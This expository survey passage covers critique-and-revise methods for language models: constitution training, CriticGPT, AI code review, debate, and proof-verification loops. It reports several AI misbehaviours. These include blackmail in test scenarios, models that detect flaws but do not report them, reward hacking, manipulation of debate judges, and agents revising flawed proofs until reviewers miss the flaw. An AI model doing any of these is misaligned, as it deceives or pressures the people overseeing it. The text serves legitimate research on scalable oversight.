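Developers cannot write a training example for every situation, so the principles have to affect behaviour in new ones. Fine-tuning on revised answers may not achieve this. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 answers revised with Reflect, and its average rating for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, with no principles in the prompt. But running Reflect on fine-tuned models could give worse results than running it on a model without this fine-tuning. They suggest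 that the fine-tuned models had learned what a compliant answer looks like, such as mentioning principles by name, and that their self-ratings then missed the violations.

The group's next method, described in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains models in a procedure rather than a fixed set of values. Five models were trained to draft, criticise and revise answers under principles that changed from one request to the next. The reward favours revisions that improve on the draft. On its own, this would encourage deliberately poor drafts, a problem SCoRe also had to avoid, so a second comparison penalises drafts worse than the original model's.

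A judge model compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models, which were prompted to criticise and revise. On principles absent from training, it preferred the trained models' answers in 67% to 87% of comparisons. The range was 57% to 80% for financial questions and 60% to 86% for medical ones. When both had the principles in the prompt, one trained model also beat the researchers' own version of Constitutional AI, winning 77% of comparisons on general principles but only 59% on finance.

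People preferred the new method's answers 85% of the time, while the judge preferred them 91% of the time, which suggests a small bias in the judge. The trained models revised more than 90% of their drafts. When both methods revised, one model's win rate fell to 55%, which could be due to chance, so part of its advantage came from revising more often. The researchers cannot rule out that some final answers are unfaithful to the reasoning that precedes them.

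The Claude experiments tested whether training carried over across a larger gap, from giving advice to acting as an agent. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of a broader automated audit. Training on advice to users improved both, with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas. These gains make it unlikely that the model trained on advice had only memorised how to pass the tests.

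Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. A new instance of Claude again listed the problems in each document and rewrote it. Training on a large set cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to behave better. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can determine what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical fine-tuning ended up with different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.

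The tests cover a limited range of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the training would stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards. The original Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never blackmailed anyone in the tests, still showed this difference.

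## Critiques that help people judge answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on how well people can judge answers. If raters miss a bug in a program, training can reward it, and over many ratings a model may learn to write answers that look right but contain faults people overlook. A critique can be given to the rater instead of to a reviser. This can help because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A rater who didn't think to try a program on an empty list can run that test in seconds once a critic suggests it.

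### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) started this line of research at OpenAI with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned a model on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. One question was where a story about a quiet king called Steve was set. The answer was a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the story was set in the video game Minecraft.

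Raters then listed all the faults they could find in summaries of longer passages, reading only as much of each passage as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to notice.

Raters with critiques found about 50% more faults than raters working alone. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54%, and rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. Most of the extra faults were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too.

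A longer list of faults might just contain more false alarms, so the people who had written the misleading summaries checked the critiques that raters submitted.

| Misleading summaries | Working alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the gain was mostly real. But the figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because raters submitted more critiques in total. More than half of the raters who had help still missed the planted flaw.

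### Flaws a model detects but does not report

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model: writing answers, telling good ones from bad, and explaining what is wrong with the bad ones. They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each produced:

- For writing, the model gives one answer.
- For telling good from bad, it gives two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
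- For explaining, it gives two answers and a critique of each. A person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw wins.

If the second method picks better answers than the third, the model's yes-or-no judgement reflects differences in quality that its critiques do not convey. The same weights produce both, so the gap cannot come from a difference in knowledge between judge and critic. In this sense, the model has information about flaws that it does not report. For example, it might assign a high probability to a summary being wrong but write a critique that mentions only the summary's length, and a rater who relied on that critique would miss the error.

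This gap appeared for summaries and satisfiability problems, but for addition and reading comprehension the critiques did better than the yes-or-no judgement. For summaries, the gap was about the same size in larger and smaller models, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers. Some of the gap may not come from detecting specific flaws. A model could, for example, recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often contain mistakes without identifying what is wrong with a particular summary.

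### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. For this they needed people to rank critiques, which is difficult when nobody knows what bugs a program contains. Their solution was to have contractors insert bugs:

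1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
3. They run an existing AI critic, aiming for a bug that it misses at least once in three attempts.
4. They rank several critiques of the altered program, now knowing what a good critique should mention.

A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and its score became the reward for the critic. When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

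$$r+\lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A larger $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

On the inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and it caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they did not always know the software libraries involved.

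For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, the headline result is that CriticGPT's critiques were preferred 63% of the time, but it is unclear what they were compared with. The comparison is with human critiques in the paper's abstract, but with ChatGPT's critiques in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). A person had already caught each of these bugs, so the test also could not show whether CriticGPT finds natural errors that people generally miss.

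CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but far more than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so much of their contribution was checking the model's objections. Their reviews still contained more false alarms than those of people working alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading about an imaginary bug.

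The critic also found errors in existing training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Second raters who saw its critiques found a serious fault in 24% of the answers it flagged. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only flagged answers. The researchers also did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help would train a better model, which was the purpose of the project.

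### Code reviewers in daily use

Programmers now routinely receive critiques of this kind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. It can search the whole code base and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. Its developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is correct, the expected benefit of showing it is

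$$pS-V-(1-p)F$$

where $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking the comment and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour to fix later is worth showing if $p$ is above 21%. If the fault would cost only 10 minutes, $p$ has to be above 75%.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews it. But acceptance rates cover only the faults the reviewer reports, so they would not reveal faults that the model misses in both roles.

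Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false alarms. After Anthropic adopted it, the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The true share could be higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The system does not approve changes, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic designed it to support human reviewers, not replace them.

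Studies of open-source projects have more mixed results. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 278,790 conversations. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether projects merged (accepted) proposed changes after review.

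| Study | Measure | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments marked as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Changes merged when only this group reviewed them | 45.2% | 68.4% |

The first two rows measure different things, because a programmer can act on a comment without using the code it suggests. Human reviewers may spend their time on the changes they already want, so the third row does not show that AI review causes projects to reject changes.

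An unresolved comment may also be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114, developers had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the design was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Most unresolved comments received no reply, so these discussions are not typical.

Alenezi (2026) also points out, in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, that a resolved comment does not prove that anyone fixed the fault. Suppose a function should reject quantities of zero or less. A programmer might make it reject negative numbers but still accept zero, or fix it completely and then undo the repair by changing another part of the program. Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the commented lines have changed. In artificial revision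 histories, the rule wrongly treated the comment as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where the fault remained. That figure does not estimate how often this happens in real projects, but it is a reason not to treat acceptance rates as repair rates.

### Critiques of critiques

If a person cannot tell whether a critique is right, another model can criticise the critique. Saunders and colleagues proposed training such "critiquers of critiquers" as part of recursive reward modelling, in which people use one AI assistant to help them train the next. In Dung's chains of attack and defence, the second critic defends an answer by attacking a mistaken critique that would otherwise go unanswered.

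The extra level is most clearly useful as a filter, as in Anthropic's reviewer and OSVerify, where a model judges one proposed error at a time. It helped less when the replies went to a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming and logic problems and defended its answers, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. Leaving out the rebuttals, in which each side responded to the other, made no measurable difference. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit.

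The two results are compatible. Filtering is a narrower task than the original review, while a rebuttal may only give the judge another claim to check. McAleese and colleagues also say they do not know when another level of critique becomes worthwhile.

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest in which two models defend different answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning. The multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues, by contrast, has no judge.

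The hope is that a judge can settle a large dispute by checking one small point. Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one invoice:

1. The honest model asks its opponent for separate totals for the first and second halves.
2. If these do not add up to the opponent's overall total, the judge can see the error at once. If they do, and the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too.
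3. The honest model picks a wrong half and asks the opponent to divide it again.
4. After 10 rounds, the dispute is about a single invoice, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The judge reads it.

The judge never adds up the invoices and does not need to know where the error is. *AI safety via debate* uses complexity theory to make a similar argument that, under ideal play, debate lets a judge with limited time decide problems far too large to check directly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies the same principle to testing models. Its judges cannot assess a whole answer, so they rule only on whether one specific, falsifiable claim holds.

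The argument requires the honest model to identify which half is wrong. The 2018 proposal assumed that this model could simulate an exponential number of computing steps, which quickly becomes impossibly large. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

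Few real disputes can be broken into parts as neatly as an arithmetic sum. A report can mislead through many slight exaggerations, none serious enough to settle the dispute on its own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) raises a related difficulty: debate loses some of its theoretical advantage when checking an answer requires deriving it independently, which is much harder than spotting one local error.

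### When a false critique persuades the judge

The main objection to all these methods is that a judge too weak to find a flaw may also be too weak to tell when a critique has invented one. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a bad one. In a debate, the other side can respond to a false critique, but the judge still has to decide which side to believe.

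In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily style sways human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's view. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The right and wrong sides used the manipulative style equally often, so it helped whichever side used it.

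They kept only manipulations that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates would reward it for finding manipulations that work.

People can still learn from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

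The 16-point gain from debate is smaller than it looks because the participants started below 50%. They would have gained almost 9 of those points by abandoning their beliefs and tossing a coin. The gain was larger when small groups combined their judgements in a vote weighted by each person's confidence, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate. Further discussion among the judges added no measurable improvement.

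Results for AI judges varied by model. With no beliefs planted in the prompt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. These judges knew far more about the topics at the start than the human participants did, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

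Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They paired strong models as critics with weaker judges, and the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critics were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique and relied on the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can test whether it recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims.

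### Answers beyond any person's competence

Researchers could score these experiments only because somebody already knew the right answer. Contractors had planted the bugs that CriticGPT looked for, the detective stories came with solutions, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves. Experts could confirm even the errors that OSVerify found in research papers.

The studies therefore provide good evidence that critiques can help people notice faults they could recognise but miss because they read too little, lack a particular fact or trust their first impression. It is much less clear what happens when nobody could recognise the fault even after a critic had described it. OpenAI concedes that even an expert with a model's help may not judge correctly on an extremely complex task.

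Smaller questions are not always easier, so a critic can break up a problem without ever reaching a point that a person can check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Assessing it may require answering difficult economic questions, which may themselves depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

Experiments often use a weak AI judge and a stronger model to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than they are. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge and the stronger model had similar designs and training data, and the researchers caution that a gap between people and a superhuman system could produce different kinds of failure.

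Omissions may be the hardest failure to detect. A person can check a critique and reject it, but gets no warning of a flaw that no critic reports, even if a critic has detected it. When researchers plant bugs, they can count how many a critic missed, but they have no list of flaws to check against when nobody fully understands the answer.

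## Which tasks benefit

People can judge a critique most easily when a task sets explicit conditions for a correct answer. Stav and colleagues found that models also revise their own answers best on such tasks. They tested five models without outside feedback on six benchmarks: satisfiability problems, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (23 difficult tasks), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge), and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

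### Satisfiability problems and exam questions

On satisfiability problems, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. The table compares these problems with the exam questions. The recovery and harm rates, in percent, are calculated from the reported outcomes, and the changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Satisfiability: recovery | Harm | Change | Exam: recovery | Harm | Change |
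|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 | 6 | +30.3 | 10 | 63 | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 0 | +18.0 | 12 | 77 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 1 | +14.1 | 17 | 63 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 1 | +22.2 | 19 | 52 | +7.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 0 | +3.0 | 16 | 27 | +1.2 |

The critique step explains most of the difference. The prompt stated that every formula had a solution and instructed the models to check each clause in turn. Because this check is conclusive, a model that does it carefully will also leave a correct answer unchanged. The same explanation applies to planning and code, where a program can often do the checking.

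The exam questions offer no such test. When revising, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers, many of which may have been lucky guesses that a second attempt would not repeat. Accuracy still rose because few of the first answers were right. By the break-even rule, if more than about 14% of Claude Haiku 4.5's first answers had been right, revision would have lowered its accuracy at the same rates of gaining and losing right answers. Only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant.

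Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with extra independent attempts, so some of the gains may come from having a second try. A short program could also check answers to satisfiability problems with less computation than self-critique. The result is more useful for explaining when self-critique works than for justifying its use on these problems.

### Verifiability and reasoning

Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. Revision tended to help more on tasks that scored higher on either measure. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.65 between verifiability and the average gain from revision, and 0.54 between reasoning and that gain.

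| Task | Verifiability | Reasoning | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (deducing an arrangement from clues) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Counting objects | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 50 | 94 | +6.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Sports questions | 17 | 33 | −2.5 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Performance on zebra puzzles improved a lot despite a low verifiability score, probably because a second pass gives the model another chance at a long deduction. Counting objects takes less reasoning, but a model can easily check its answer by counting again. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a gain, as the geometric shapes task shows.

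First-draft accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so differences in the recovery and harm rates seem to have mattered more across these tasks than how many first drafts were right. But the sample is small, and averaging over models tends to strengthen a correlation. When the five models were analyzed individually, the correlation with verifiability was significant for three and the correlation with reasoning for two.

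### Word games

In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. There is no single right clue, so reviewing one means comparing it with alternatives rather than looking for an error. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Frequent revision is not always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29. Claude Haiku 4.5's weakness was judging whether the new clue was better than the old one. If a model replaces nearly every draft, developers should test whether the new versions are better.

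### Competition proofs

A proof is harder to check than a list of clauses, but a model can still examine it step by step. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop on this idea for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems. One model plays all the roles:

1. It writes a solution, with instructions to be rigorous and to admit if the solution is incomplete.
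2. It reviews and improves its work.
3. As a verifier, it checks every step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete.
4. In an optional step, it reviews this list and deletes false alarms.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes verification five times and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

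Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. *MathArena* (2025), which describes a project for testing models on new contests, reports that models scored below 40% on the same problems without the pipeline. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best, so more attempts and a simple choice among them were not enough. However, Huang and Yang ran their pipeline repeatedly and did not match the amount of computation used in MathArena's test. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints for two problems. Later runs solved both without hints but used more computation.

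An independent test provides better evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd place.

At least two parts of the loop could explain the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft, so step 2 let it continue unfinished work. The verifier then found faults and determined when the loop stopped. Huang and Yang did not test the pipeline with one step removed, so how much each part contributed is unknown. DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained for a similar cycle, also solved five of the six problems.

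### Research proofs

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that applies the critique-and-revise loop to research. A generator writes a solution and a verifier checks it. The verifier sends a solution with minor faults to a reviser and returns a badly flawed one to the generator. This continues until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

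*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) compares Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel. Both used the same base model. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 95.1%, while Deep Think reached about 90% with its largest amount of computation. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think about 38%. Aletheia used less computation than Deep Think's largest runs, so extra computation cannot explain its lead.

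The separate verifier is the most likely explanation. Feng and colleagues found that separating a model's final answer from the reasoning behind it let the model recognise flaws it had previously missed. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer seem better supported than it is, which would also explain why a fresh context helps. The verifier also allows Aletheia to report failure instead of giving an answer. It answered fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, but more than 82% of those answers were right.

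The verifier was much less reliable on open problems. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, with an earlier base model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. It returned 212 answers, of which mathematicians could mark 200 as right or wrong:

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
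| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The literature already contained solutions to 9 of the 13 problems in the last row. The second row shows a gap in the review. A verifier that focuses on the steps of a proof can approve a sound proof of the wrong statement, so it also needs to check whether the statement is the one the questioner meant.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rethlas, a system that separates the roles more strictly. Its generator keeps a continuous record of partial results and dead ends, so it can avoid repeating failures. According to Liu, one of the system's developers, each submission goes to a referee with a fresh context that sees only the proof and its references. Rethlas accepts a proof only if the referee finds no errors or gaps.

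Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. A second agent translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Liu also compares Rethlas with models used alone on three other problems:

| Problem | Model alone | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
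| A conjecture about matroids, which generalise the idea of independence | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| The Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra, with OSVerify as referee: proof without guidance |

Besides the loop, Rethlas also differed in having a search engine for theorems, which found a result crucial to solving Anderson's problem. On another matroid problem, Rethlas's referee rejected the drafts from all three runs. A larger system called Danus, which runs several such loops in parallel and shares the facts they verify, solved it in about five days. The difficulty on that problem was finding a proof rather than checking one.

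### Case studies and controlled tests

Comparisons like Liu's are weaker evidence than they look, because a system's builders can choose which problems to report. Suppose two systems each have an independent 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Each will solve about 20, but both will solve only about 4 of the same ones. If the builders of the first system report only its 20 successes, the second will have failed on about 16 of them and will look worse, although the two are equally good.

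The same caution applies when Feng and colleagues report that Deep Think, using twice the computation, solved only 8 of Aletheia's 13 Erdős problems. The comparison leaves out the 687 problems Aletheia did not solve, some of which Deep Think might have solved. Liu describes the notes on Rethlas as biased and based on personal experience. A single failure by the other model is also weak evidence, since it might succeed on a second attempt.

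In a controlled test, the testers choose the problems in advance and report every result. Epoch AI ran one on the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system in which agents work in parallel and reviewers must approve each report. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Epoch AI entered the problems itself and that the developers could not see them. The table lists this result with those from the other tests that used a fixed set of problems.

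| System and test | Base model | With the loop | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad pipeline, university contest | 57.7% | 94.5% | Not matched |
| Aletheia, olympiad-style proofs | About 90% | 95.1% | Less than the base model's largest runs |
| Aletheia, PhD-level exercises | About 38% | About 46% | Less than the base model's largest runs |
| AI co-mathematician, 48 research-level problems | 19% | 48% | Probably more, with different tools |

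Only Aletheia's tests rule out extra computation as the explanation, but its developers ran them. The AI co-mathematician's test was independent, but only the base model had a token limit. Its gain over the base model therefore reflects the whole system, including its literature search and programming tools.

Review can also go wrong in such systems. Zheng and colleagues observed agents that could not fix a flawed argument and instead kept revising it until the reviewers no longer detected the flaw. In other cases, the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each revision. A rejected proof can still be useful to an expert. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory, a reviewer found a gap in the proof. Lackenby read the criticism, saw how to fill the gap, and completed the solution with the system's help.

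### Factual answers

A model may know a fact that it failed to use in its draft. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, is designed for this case:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers each question, preferably without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with these answers.

For example, a model may include Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but answer "Chicago" when asked directly where she was born, and can then remove her from the list. Most of the improvement comes from step 3, where the model answers a narrow question in a fresh context and so is less likely to repeat the claim in the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported fewer false statements in lists, short answers and longer texts, though they tested models that are now old.

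In Stav and colleagues' experiments, a general review added little when the necessary knowledge was missing. Revision lowered accuracy on sports questions and raised it only slightly on the expert exam, where it also changed many right answers to wrong ones. Their critic did not use separate verification questions, as Chain-of-Verification does, so these results do not test that method directly.

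When a model does not know a fact, the useful part of the critique-and-revise loop is external feedback. Without web access, the model behind Aletheia sometimes cited nonexistent papers to support its proofs. Feng and colleagues found that adding a search tool was not enough, but extensive training in using it made invented papers much rarer. The remaining errors were harder to notice. In one, the model attributed a theorem to a real 1976 paper that does not contain it.

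Rethlas made a similar mistake in its proof about algebraic groups. It has to quote every outside result in full, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. It instead cited a survey whose version of the theorem lacked the part the proof required. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to compare the source's exact wording with the claim, not just confirm that the source exists.

### Open-ended writing

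Researchers usually judge essays and stories by the preferences of people or models. Human comparisons of RCO's critic in 2025 and of Bell and colleagues' trained models in 2026 suggest that training can make revisions more appealing. But both studies compared two ways of revising, and neither measured how often people would have preferred the original draft.

One task in Stav and colleagues' experiment uses *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. It comes close to a test of taste, because the funniest caption depends on what readers enjoy. The task had the lowest verifiability score of all, 4 out of 100, and revision improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Choosing a caption is much simpler than writing an essay, but the result shows that revision does not always bring a model's judgement closer to people's.

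A critique-and-revise loop improves only what the critic checks, so a critic that looks for logical errors will not make the text clearer. Danus, for example, has a model write up its mathematical results and revise the paper until a verifier accepts it. According to Liu, the verified papers were still hard to read, with overly compressed steps and unusual notation. Pharos, which replaced Danus, begins with an outline, pairs the writer of each section with a verifier, and follows a style based on expert writing.

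A revision may also be preferred just because it looks more professional. Zheng and colleagues point out that mathematicians tend to associate a well-typeset document with careful reasoning, but language models produce excellent typesetting even when their reasoning is faulty. For writing, it is safer to give the critic specific criteria about the intended reader and to check the facts separately from the style.

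### Stronger models and the cost of a review

Gemini Pro, the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' experiment, gained only 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points on the satisfiability problems, reasoning tasks and exam questions. On the satisfiability problems, it had little room to improve, because 97% of its first answers were right. On the exam questions, it corrected wrong answers about as often as the other models did, but it started with more right answers that revision could make wrong.

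A later review is also less useful if the model already checks its work while answering. Suppose that without any checking, a model would make 30 errors in 100 answers, of which 20 are slips it can recognise and 10 come from missing knowledge. A review that catches 80% of the slips corrects 16 answers. If the model already does this check as it reasons, only 4 slips remain, and an equally good second review corrects about 3. The second review takes as much computation as the first, and the 10 errors from missing knowledge remain in both cases.

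A better model can thus do on its own what an earlier model did with a loop. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems, as many as Huang and Yang's pipeline. By January 2026, a new version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the July version on olympiad-style problems. Aletheia still improved on that new version. A separate review still seems useful when a problem is too long or difficult for the model to check reliably within its first answer.

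According to Liu, detailed instructions that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, and Pharos omits several that Danus needed. But separate roles and a limited context for each agent may remain useful, because even a strong model can lose track of a long task.

The number of extra calls varies as much as the benefit. On satisfiability problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed about 6 extra calls for each additional right answer. On the reasoning tasks without answer options, Gemini Pro needed about 140, because each review took two calls and accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Even if the first solution passes, the Olympiad pipeline needs at least one call to write it, one to improve it and five to verify it, and each failed verification adds more.

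Reviews also take time. Several verifications of the same draft can run at once, but each revision has to wait for a critique, and the next critique has to wait for that revision. The AI co-mathematician had up to 48 hours for each problem in Epoch AI's test, though most attempts finished much sooner. People may then have to check the results. Aletheia worked through the 700 Erdős problems in about a week, but mathematicians needed almost two more weeks to narrow down its 212 answers for specialists to examine closely.
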